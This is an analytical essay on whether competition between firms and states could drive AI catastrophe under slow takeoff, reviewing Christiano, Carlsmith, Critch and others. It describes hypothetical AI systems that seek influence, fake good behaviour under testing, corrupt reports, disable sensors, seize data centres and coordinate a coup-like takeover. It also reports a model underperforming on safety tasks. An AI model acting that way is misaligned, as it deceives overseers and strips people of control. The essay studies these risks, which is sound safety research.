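# Competitive pressure and the argument for AI catastrophe under slow takeoff

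## What the argument needs once fast takeoff is dropped

The argument for AI catastrophe is roughly that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and then either die or lose any further say over the future. Versions from the 2000s and early 2010s assumed that AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to notice and fix a mistake. Many writers now expect this to take years. If it does, the argument needs another explanation for why mistakes would go unfixed, and the usual one is competition between companies and between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts loss of control among the risks of a race between the United States and China, but adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

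### How slow is slow

Researchers call AI's progress from roughly human ability to far greater ability "takeoff", and they disagree about where slow ends and fast begins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the older argument famous, defined slow takeoff as taking decades or centuries, moderate takeoff as taking months or years, and fast takeoff as taking minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group, lists this scale alongside an economic test from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the best-known defender of the gradual view. His test counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

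Even Christiano's slow takeoff is much faster than ordinary economic growth. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, whereas one growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate in Bostrom's terms. The argument about competition needs only a looser definition, in which takeoff is slow if it lasts years, with wide deployment along the way, and fast if it lasts days to months, possibly inside one laboratory. No one has ruled out a fast takeoff, and Christiano still gave it about one chance in three, according to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

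### What speed did for the older argument

The idea of a sudden jump goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recount, Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then spot further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom gave this "intelligence explosion" a simple form:

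rate of growth in intelligence = effort applied ÷ difficulty of further improvement

The effort that goes into improving an AI grows slowly while people do the work. Past a crossover point, the AI does most of the work itself, so effort rises with its intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence and the difficulty of further improvement stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, but if difficulty rises steeply enough, growth peters out. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) collected early doubts about this account. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, thought that intelligence consists of many separate skills that can't all be improved in one place, so one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world.

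The older argument depended on fast takeoff more than its readers may have noticed. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski traces three conclusions in Bostrom's book to the assumption of a sudden jump in capability. They are that one AI system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no rival could resist it, that engineers could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that a system might behave well while weak and turn on its makers once strong, the "treacherous turn". These conclusions look weaker if progress is gradual. A system slightly ahead of its rivals cannot simply overpower them, and clumsier systems would presumably attempt deception earlier and get caught.

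Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, that if AI progresses gradually, small failures should come before large ones. His example was a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be handling the object. Engineers who see such failures can test remedies on crude systems and adapt them as the systems improve, with help from AI tools that do not exist yet. Garfinkel did not think foresight guarantees a solution, and pointed to climate change, which people saw coming and still have not dealt with adequately.

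Part of the older worry does not depend on a sudden jump in AI capability. A commenter on Adamczewski's post observed that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, while a gradual loss of control depends on the gap between AI systems and people, which can open slowly. The argument must still explain why people would not repair misaligned systems early, while the systems are weak. The commenter's answer was that early systems may be hard to fix and yet "aligned enough" to be useful, so people keep using them. *Continuity Assumptions*, a forum post on gradual progress, says that "continuity does not imply safety". That is true, but it does not explain the lack of early repairs either, and competition is meant to fill that gap in the argument.

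### The argument in five premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, offers a good model for laying such an argument out. Carlsmith breaks the case for catastrophe into six premises, assumes no fast takeoff, and gives each premise a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones are true. The product came to about 5% by 2070; a year later Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The version that relies on competition needs five premises:

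1. Companies, governments and individuals deploy capable AI widely, over a period of years.
2. People can align these systems and keep them under oversight, but only at a real cost.
3. Competition leads developers, users and states to skip part of that cost.
4. People do not correct the resulting failures, or the resulting drift away from what they want, in time.
5. The AI systems involved hold enough power for the loss to be permanent.

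Together, these five premises imply catastrophe. Someone who gave each premise an 80% probability, conditional on the ones before it, would give all five together about 33%. At 50% each, the figure would be about 3%. That person might still fear AI for other reasons, since the calculation covers only this one route to disaster.

An AI system has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what the person or organization it works for wants. A bank's trading system can be intent-aligned and still make a blunder, or harm everyone else by doing exactly what the bank wants. *Oversight* is people checking, approving or being able to reverse what AI systems do. The *safety cost* is the time, money or performance that a developer or user gives up to get alignment and keep oversight, such as three more months of testing or staff who must approve each large payment. Carlsmith and others call it the "alignment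 tax".

*Moderately hard alignment* means that known or foreseeable methods work but require real sacrifices. Premise 2 assumes this middle case because competition matters little at either extreme. If safety required no sacrifice, no one would gain by skipping it. If alignment were out of reach, even the most careful developer would fail, and a treaty that ended all rivalry would help only if it also stopped people building the systems. Some people do think alignment is out of reach. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden takeoff) asks why Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, expect alignment to fail even with gradual progress, when sceptics see plenty of room to adjust it along the way. The answer depends mainly on the technical problem, and rivalry between firms is at most a secondary factor.

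In the five-premise argument, *catastrophe* means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Other works define it differently. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, so a war that killed that many people would qualify even if the survivors rebuilt and went on governing themselves. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach. Under that definition, loss of control counts only if the AI systems would make much worse use of the future than people would, so Carlsmith needs a sixth premise that they would. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper on AI in control systems, is closer to the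 five-premise argument because it lists "durable disempowerment of humanity" beside extinction and unrecoverable collapse.

Premise 5 concerns permanence, and it does not require a single all-powerful machine. Carlsmith compares the situation to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no one person or government rules it. Many competing AI systems could leave people in a similar position, but they might also fail to. Carlsmith points out that a system may outperform the best individual workers without outperforming large organisations that have good technology, including AI that people have aligned.

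The argument now relies on premise 4 where it used to rely on speed, and much of the disagreement is about that premise. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the chains of reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. The two men disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun's reasoning even treats rivalry as helpful, on the premise that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no single actor keeps a decisive lead.

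Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that writers of gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out the people who organise against a technology, the officials who answer them, and the conflicts that can divert or reverse a trend. This is a fair reason to ask for a defence of premise 4, though resistance can also arrive late or push in the wrong direction. A takeoff that is slow by engineering standards can also be too fast for a parliament to respond "in time". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that accelerated progress would force decisions on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are designed for, with no room for slow trial and error.

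### Racing and selection

Premise 3 groups together two competitive processes that can each lead to skimping on safety, and they call for different remedies.

*Racing* means that rivals are each trying to build or deploy something first, so taking time for safety could make them lose. For example, according to *Vital Foresight*, Boeing faced growing pressure from Airbus and altered its successful 737 to get a new design quickly. Safety checks indicated that the altered aircraft could become unstable in rare circumstances. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

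*Selection* happens when some AI systems, firms or practices spread in place of others because they grow faster or people copy them more. It doesn't require anyone to hurry or even to know of a rival. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and regards large families as a blessing. Many members leave, but the average woman has nine children in the figures Bostrom cites, so the sect has grown, and it could do so without trying to outnumber its neighbours.

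The same arithmetic applies to firms. Two firms might start at the same size, with one growing 25% a year and the other 20% because it pays people to check what its AI does. The firm that skips the checks would have about 55% of their combined business after five years and 69% after twenty, even if neither changed its habits. Selection on a small difference is slow, so a takeoff lasting only a few years would leave little time for it to have an effect. It would be faster if the difference were larger or if other firms quickly copied the winner.

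*Competitive pressure* means racing and selection together. Carlsmith describes how each can take over from the other. Developers who invest less in alignment may scale up faster. If the cautious ones cut corners to keep up, they are racing. If they refuse, selection may still leave the most powerful systems with the least cautious developers. A promise among rivals not to hurry could therefore end a race without stopping selection, unless it also covered the practices that let one side grow faster.

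### Necessary, sufficient, or only harmful

Writers who say competition could lead to catastrophe can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. This section assumes slow takeoff and moderately hard alignment.

Competition is *necessary* for catastrophe if there would be no catastrophe without competitive pressure. It is *sufficient* if competitive pressure will bring one about without any further bad luck or bad judgement. The claim that competition *raises the probability* of catastrophe is far weaker than either. If the chance of catastrophe were 2% without competitive pressure and 10% with it, competition would make catastrophe five times as likely without being necessary or sufficient for it.

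The Boeing case shows how a factor can be necessary without being sufficient. If Boeing would have taken the time to design out the instability without pressure from Airbus, then that pressure was necessary for the crashes. But it cannot have been sufficient, because the two companies had competed for decades without that result. The crashes also required an aircraft with a particular weakness and a failure to address that weakness before passengers boarded. Carlsmith similarly observes that drug companies have strong reasons to be first to market but do not race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market itself keep minimum safety standards fairly high.

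The claim that competitive pressure is strictly necessary for catastrophe is hard to defend for AI too. A developer with no rivals might release a dangerous system out of overconfidence, for profit, or to cure a disease, and Carlsmith lists all of these among the factors that encourage deployment. A more careful claim is that competition is needed to explain why people carry on after the danger has become plain. To be sufficient for catastrophe, competitive pressure would have to make premises 4 and 5 true as well as premise 3, which means it would have to defeat every attempt at correction and leave AI systems with lasting power.

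Researchers answer these questions differently. Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), argues that competition is dangerous because alignment is imperfect, and states that slow down to deal with flawed AI fall behind those that do not. Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that competition can be enough to cause catastrophe even if each AI serves its owner. He imagines a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need people. Dan Hendrycks argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems over ones that put human interests first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that markets and regulators reward safety, so a company can lose by neglecting it.

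## The view that competition is dangerous because alignment is imperfect

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how people could lose control of AI over several years without any one system taking its makers by surprise. Companies make money in increasingly harmful ways, countries that slow down fall behind the rest, and human intentions have less and less influence. Christiano presents both parts of the story as problems that arise "if we fail to solve intent alignment", and most of the steps depend on that failure, which competition mostly makes harder to stop.

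### Getting what people can measure

Part I begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. An adviser who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't do this, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. Machine learning, in which developers repeatedly adjust a system to score better on some measure, will help the campaign much more than the adviser.

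Christiano expects this gap to widen as AI improves. Police forces would use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe, and eventually the AI would do so by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. Investors would try to use their growing profits to change the world, but their advisers would only convince them that they were succeeding. People would notice some of this, choose better measures and ban the worst tricks, which would work for a while. Eventually the automated economy would become too complicated for people to judge, so they would hand that job to more AI systems with measurable targets of their own.

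The catastrophe here results almost entirely from failed alignment. The investors lose control because their advisers aren't trying to do what they want, and the repairs fail because no one knows how to make an AI pursue something that nobody can measure. Christiano mentions competition between states in a single sentence, where he writes that some of them "may really put on the brakes" but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. A world government would have a better chance of stopping because it would have no rivals. It would still have to recognise that something was wrong, and Christiano expects even well-informed people to disagree about that, since for some time people really would be getting richer.

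His example of companies is less clear-cut. Companies would use profit to measure how well they serve their customers, and pursuing profit would eventually mean manipulating those customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. But an AI that steals for a company may be doing what the company's owners want. If so, it is intent-aligned, and the harm comes from the owners' aims and perhaps from pressure to match other firms. Some of Part I could therefore happen even if intent alignment succeeded, though Christiano does not present it that way.

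### Systems that seek influence

Part II is about the possibility that training produces systems that seek influence, which for Christiano includes control of the military. Training searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of turning what a system observes into what it does, and keeps those that score well. While developers are still testing an influence-seeking system, its best route to influence is to do the job well, so it scores as highly as a system that aims only to do the job.

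Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. One reason to worry is that many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, whereas its developers intended a narrow range of goals. But training changes a system gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right goals while it is still too simple to fake them. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

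Influence-seeking behavior would be hard to remove from AI systems once it was there. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. Screening works only while the screeners understand more than the systems they screen do. When AI does most of the screening, the screening systems may have the same flaw.

For a long time the influence-seeking systems would provide useful services, with an occasional scandal such as an automated company disappearing with the money. Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and those systems would then have less reason to behave well. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off the first few failures, which would worsen the shock and cause more failures, in what Christiano calls a "correlated automation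 failure". Afterwards people would face systems too sophisticated to get rid of. People could also lose control quietly, as when a general finds that an automated army ignores an order.

The selection in this account is mainly done by developers when they train a system. A laboratory with no rivals would select in the same way, and Christiano writes that in a fast takeoff the same basic problems would occur inside one laboratory. He even mentions competition as a possible safeguard, because influence-seeking patterns tend to take over unless competitors or a deliberate effort hold them back. Rivalry between states is one of several things that might trigger the final collapse.

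In the comments on *What failure looks like*, one reader doubted its ending, in which AI systems revolt together. The reader argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they might police one another, and noted that the world's leaders don't all stage coups at once, although they could. A reply pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. The first reader thought a joint revolt would be difficult for systems with about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy for systems with as much power as a country. If that is right, rivalry among many smaller AI systems could make such a revolt less likely.

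### Competition as an aggravating factor

Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, replied to the post with several other routes to disaster, one of which relies on competition. Dai suggested that AI-run companies can merge much more smoothly than human-run ones. Some countries might forbid such mergers for safety, but others would allow them in order to gain an edge, until a single AI ran a whole economy and turned on people. Christiano called this a risk factor that would compound his own scenario without changing its outline. He wanted to describe failure under "business as usual", so that readers could separate objections to the claim that any risk exists from objections to things that would make it worse, such as war or a fast takeoff.

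Christiano was more specific about the role of competition in an interview with Filan (2021), who asked why people wouldn't fix AI systems as problems appeared. Christiano compared a misaligned AI to an employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews. Such an employee can do a lot of useful work. If the employee cheats to look good this week, the employer can stop the cheating by judging the whole month's work. Each such fix deals with every failure seen so far. But the employee still cares only about the review, and if almost all the world's workers were like this, they might one day be able to take over the reviewing. An employer could carry on without being obviously foolish, because nobody would have seen that kind of failure before.

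Christiano told Filan that the main risk factor is how hard the underlying problem is. If there is an easy remedy, people who ask for it have a reasonably good chance of getting it. But if the only advice is to be scared and stop using valuable systems, he expects everyone to reply that someone else would do it even worse. Returning to human labour would also be a hard coordination problem, because nothing else would do the work as efficiently as the AI systems.

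On Christiano's account, competitive pressure is strongest when no one can name a clear remedy. The argument is therefore somewhat weaker if alignment is only moderately hard, because a regulator who knows which methods work can require every company to use them. "Someone else will do it worse" is then a poor excuse for a company that doesn't. The argument keeps some force because the methods are costly, so each company still has a reason to wait until the others use them too.

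Christiano wrote in the comments on his post that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He told Filan that alignment failures make the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, an estimate that includes the chance that nothing goes wrong.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected that the world would not stay half-aligned for long. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and undo most of the earlier damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything. Another commenter similarly expected AI to improve human reasoning, whereas Part I assumes that human reasoning will simply fall behind. These are good objections if enough AI labour goes into alignment. Competition could prevent that by drawing labour into products and more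 capable models, but it would have to draw away a great deal.

### A careful world that still fails

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) gives competition a larger role. "Outer alignment" means giving an AI a training target that matches what people want, and "inner alignment" means getting the AI to pursue that target. Christiano assumes that outer alignment stays unsolved, inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem, and society handles AI more competently than he expects. He placed the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations for the difficulty of alignment, society's competence and how badly things turn out, so it was not his central forecast.

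In the story, AI runs factories, designs weapons and invests people's savings. People can catch the early failures. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and in a war game some drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting the messages that would have revealed it. People respond by penalising AI systems for frauds that come to light later, auditing the auditors and adding more cameras, and these fixes work. Governments agree on treaties against some of the worst offences and make rules for tracing drone attacks back to whoever is responsible. Yet people understand less and less of what goes on, and can check one AI's reports only by asking another AI. Eventually the machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

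Competition explains why nobody stops in time. For a long time people could still shut the new factories down, but a country that did so alone would have to accept military irrelevance. The American defence establishment wants the boom to go as fast as China's, because a delay of even a few years might leave the country far behind. The rules against drone attacks, by contrast, barely reduce American competitiveness. The society Christiano describes therefore coordinates well against harms that it can see and can prevent with little loss of competitiveness, and fails only to slow down together.

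The safeguards are not enough because alignment has failed. The AI systems care about what the sensors and reports show, and people don't know how to make them care about anything more. Christiano told Critch that every machine in the story is misaligned.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, compared Christiano's story with Critch's production web. He thought that failures of alignment and coordination both made the stories much more plausible, and that the stories would no longer seem very plausible if people eliminated or greatly reduced either failure. That seems right for Christiano's story, in which people repeatedly pass up chances to stop. If so, competition is close to necessary for this route to catastrophe, though there may be others.

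Christiano guessed that the world would take 3 to 30 years to go from slightly weird to far beyond human understanding, and he set the story near the 3-year end. He thought a much slower takeoff would make the story significantly less scary, mostly because people would have more time to solve the technical problems. Competition between the United States and China could shorten that time by speeding adoption.

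Christiano's later talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes the route to catastrophe he considered most likely. By then AI systems would write most code, make most trades and fight any war, so they would also do most of the monitoring of one another. If an AI disabled a server while cheating on a task and its developers penalised it, it might learn not to cheat, or it might learn to prevent anyone from ever recording the penalty. Christiano said it was very unclear which it would learn. If one system then misbehaved, the others would expose or oppose it. But if all the most capable systems shared the flaw, each would do best to behave until it expected the rest to join in, much as in a coup.

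When an audience member objected that people might understand these systems better than he supposed, Christiano agreed that this would help, but said one could cut almost every factor in the talk "and you'd be left with some risk". Rivalry between companies hardly features in the talk, and rivalry between states appears mainly as a war that gives the machines cover. This is good evidence that Christiano does not consider competition necessary for catastrophe. He gave no figure for how much risk would remain without it, but put the plausibility of the talk's conclusions as a whole at "tens of percent".

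### Why anyone would deploy a flawed system

Carlsmith considers why people would use misaligned systems, and argues that the danger comes from those that do well in testing and offer large benefits. People would not use systems with obvious flaws. For example, companies would struggle to sell house-cleaning robots that tended to kill people's cats.

Carlsmith's analogy is a species of chimpanzee that scientists have engineered to be much cleverer than people. The chimps will design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they don't care about helping anyone and would take power if it got them more food. In a pandemic there would be strong pressure to use them anyway. Politicians who refused their help would lose elections, and companies and armies that refused it would fall behind.

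Competition is one of several pressures in this account, alongside others such as profit and prestige. Another is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the one who causes it. As with carbon emissions, each deployment might add only a little risk, and the company that gets all the benefit bears only part of that risk. This can happen even when companies are not racing.

Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5%, from April 2021, is the product of six conditional probabilities:

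| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive-looking ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
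| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The last four figures alone give about a 10% chance of catastrophe by this route once such AI is feasible and people have strong incentives to build it.

Competition matters most for the step about $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith expected less responsible developers to start using risky systems, and others to come under pressure to do the same "or get left behind". Competition also affects the step about difficulty, because a doubtful system looks more attractive to a developer who is afraid of losing, so the estimates do not fully separate technical difficulty from competition.

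If, purely for illustration, the figure for damage were 40% without competition and nothing else changed, the total would drop from about 5% to about 3%. Profit, overconfidence and the other motives would keep it from approaching zero. But if safe systems became as easy to build as unsafe ones, the 40% for difficulty would fall close to zero, and so would the total, however fierce the competition. Carlsmith's argument therefore depends more on imperfect alignment than on competition.

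Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He raised the total in May 2022 without restating his estimates for the individual steps, so it isn't clear whether he had become more worried about competition or about something else. Shah's figures, in the Alignment Newsletter, came to 3%, which he adjusted to about 4%. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but considered the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

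### Flawed systems in 2025 and 2026

Alignment may still be imperfect in the way this view requires. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that alignment might prove as difficult as the Apollo programme, and that little evidence so far had ruled this out. He thought it less likely to be as hard as the P versus NP problem, a deep question in computer science. A project on the scale of Apollo would be feasible, but expensive enough that a company could gain a good deal by skipping part of it. The first difficulty Hubinger discusses is outer alignment, which also drives Part I of Christiano's post.

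In November 2026 Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed OpenAI's disclosure that its model Astra consistently does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on tasks that advance AI capabilities. She found this concerning but thought ambitious goals were unlikely to be the cause. The same month her colleagues Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman argued that Google DeepMind's safety reports on two Gemini 4 models do not show that the risk of losing control is low. The company had concluded that the models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm.

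Astra is a mild example of what Carlsmith expected, a system with a known flaw that people use anyway because it is useful enough. It is also a problem for Shulman's objection, because a model that underperforms on alignment research will be less useful for building better-aligned successors. Neither case shows how far competition influenced the decision to release these models.

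## The view that competition is enough even if each AI serves its owner

In Christiano's scenarios, people lose control because their AI systems pursue different goals from theirs. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks humanity could die out even if no single machine, company or government caused it. He argued this in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where "multipolar" means having many powerful actors. If he is right, competition among owners and their machines could cause a catastrophe even if every AI served its owner.

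### Processes that outlast any one company

Critch calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends towards the same result no matter who carries out which step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives if the people at the front drop to the back. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea and comments online as tkgilbert, explained that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, can account for an outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

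The production web is Critch's main example. Competing software companies sell a tool that studies a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. The tool turns out to be able to do nearly all of managers' work, and firms that don't use it begin to fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and over time they form a small economy by trading with each other. Eventually firms in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can supply everything the others need, and the group no longer depends on anyone outside it.

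For a long time this looks like good news. Workers leave with generous retirement packages and goods become very cheap. Regulators can't work out how the firms produce so much, because the firms pay one another in digital currencies that leave few records for auditors. It is also hard to take the firms to court, because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, who aren't worse off. By the time people are sure that the firms no longer serve them, they depend too much on the factories to shut them down. The firms go on to deplete resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

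Critch retells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on what the firms are doing and how it will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their own rules or lose importance, and officials who want to close the web down would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who relies on them. In a much faster version, software organisations give away houses to win public goodwill and start to cover the Earth with factories in the second year.

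Critch therefore doubts that stopping or aligning one company would help much. If a regulator closed one automated builder, its customers would go to another. If a board insisted on keeping human managers, the firm would lose business to faster rivals and matter less each year. Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop, such as a thermostat, that pushes a system back on course after a disturbance. For this reason, he wants people both to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and to give AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside. He regards both measures as valuable and "arguably necessary".

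A later reviewer of Critch's post, who had everyone they mentored study it, thought its scenarios relied too heavily on efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to how automation changes a service. Such friction would probably delay the production web more than prevent it, since the pressure to automate would remain. But in a takeoff that lasts years, a delay gives people more time to see where things are heading.

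### Who is accountable

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) places the production web in a wider scheme that sorts every large-scale harm from AI into six types, according to who is accountable for it and what the technology's creators expected or intended. The scheme is a series of questions, each asked only if the answer to the previous one is yes.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
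| Did its creators expect it to have a major effect on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation (if yes, Type 6: state weaponisation) |

Most of their examples are fictional. In a Type 2 case, a company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks. In a Type 3 case, an email assistant learns that nervous users accept more of its suggestions, so it makes them more nervous. In a Type 4 case, a company's automated tests show that it gains users by setting them against one another, and the company continues because this is profitable. For Type 1, they cite a real precedent, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and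 wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People later stepped in and reversed the damage.

Competition most obviously drives Type 1, where no one is in charge of the whole. It can also drive Type 4, if a company keeps a harmful product because it fears losing ground, and Type 6, if states arm themselves against each other. It may contribute to Types 2 and 3 by leading developers to cut short the tests that would have revealed a problem. It has least to do with Type 5, since terrorists can act without any commercial rivals.

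Critch and Russell break the production web down into four steps:

1. AI spreads during a period when it benefits its users.
2. People gradually hand over control, because competition rewards institutions that automate and that deal with other automated institutions.
3. People cannot agree on when, or how much, to slow down or stop.
4. Once the automated companies can supply one another, they have no commercial incentive to protect human well-being, and they eventually do harm.

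Competition explains the second step well and part of the third, since any country that might stop would risk losing business to the others. Competition alone doesn't explain the fourth step, because a company with no commercial reason to feed people might still feed its owners if they told it to. People already use companies for unprofitable purposes, and an obedient company would comply.

The story avoids this difficulty by giving the companies other objectives. In the 2021 version, each company roughly aims to maximise production, although its true objectives are a large and opaque set of numbers that its developers tuned to yield productive business practices. In the 2023 version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. In both versions, people eventually realise that these objectives are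 misaligned with their long-term well-being. So it is not clear that each AI serves its owner, at least in the story as Critch first told it. Competition explains why the companies automate, trade among themselves and escape regulation, but not why their owners end up with nothing.

### Why the shareholders would lose

Christiano raised this objection in the comments on Critch's post. He thought the post was similar in many ways to his own *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, but he saw the production web as another case of misaligned AI. He argued that a company that served its shareholders would automate as quickly as its rivals, join the same trade network and produce just as efficiently, so it would have a great deal of wealth to hand over to them. He could not see what would stop it from doing so. He pointed out that human traders also compete to produce more, and most of what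 they make ends up as things people want.

He also asked why a loyal automated chief executive that could see disaster coming wouldn't warn the board. And if the machines could secure electricity for their factories, he asked, why wouldn't they put the same effort into securing food and air for their owners? Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher on AI risk, had a similar reaction and thought the systems in the stories were not aligned with their users.

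Critch replied by describing how a well-aligned AI chief executive might drift. At first it meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. These meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act more and more on its own. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Each board wishes the others would stop doing the same, but the boards never reach an agreement, and Critch suggests that antitrust law may be one reason. The company moves away from what its owners want even though nobody disobeys an order.

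Critch could tell the story this way because he thinks of alignment as a matter of degree. He warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were exactly 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to alignment only if small errors accumulate and nobody corrects them. A board that met its chief executive once a year, or whenever something looked odd, would correct some of them.

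Christiano did not consider such a system aligned. He thought standard examples of misalignment included an AI that keeps its owner content with each decision while drifting further from what the owner really wants, and an AI that understands its actions will lead to its owner's death and behaves well only when someone can check.

The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. If intent alignment means trying to do what the owner wants, an AI chief executive that skips its meetings because the board told it to can still be aligned afterwards. If the executive knows that its course will kill the directors and doesn't tell them, it is much harder to call it aligned. Critch's account is most convincing if the executive doesn't know about the danger either, but then a very capable system would have to miss a danger that Critch could foresee in 2021.

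Another commenter thought Christiano and Critch might be imagining different kinds of meeting. If a small team could realign the AI in a couple of days, then it was only slightly misaligned, and competition explains why the company didn't do so. If realigning it took a large share of the effort that went into training it, then it was badly misaligned all along. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects these checks to become much harder as AI improves, whereas Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become uneconomic.

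Moderately hard alignment covers both possibilities, but in Critch's version, the easier the checks are, the less a company gains by dropping them. Christiano thought looking after human values took so few resources that those who did it would lose ground to competitors only very slowly, and he used savings rates to show how slowly. Critch agreed that it takes very few resources in the long run but expected the disadvantage to be larger early in a takeoff, when companies that care only about power could pull ahead quickly.

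Critch explained where that advantage would come from by imagining two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares more about efficient business emerges in one of them, a change too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. The change makes the first culture more productive, until the second feels threatened and lets a similar group grow. Critch expected the two groups to cooperate with each other better than their original cultures do, and eventually to overwhelm those cultures.

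Christiano asked for an example using the American and Chinese makers of some product. He argued that an American company that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold it, so competition should favour selling, which also benefits the United States. Critch answered that automated companies would be better at negotiating, and that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained by it. That is a reason to expect good bargains between companies, but only a weak reason to expect companies to turn against their owners, so Christiano's argument is stronger on this point.

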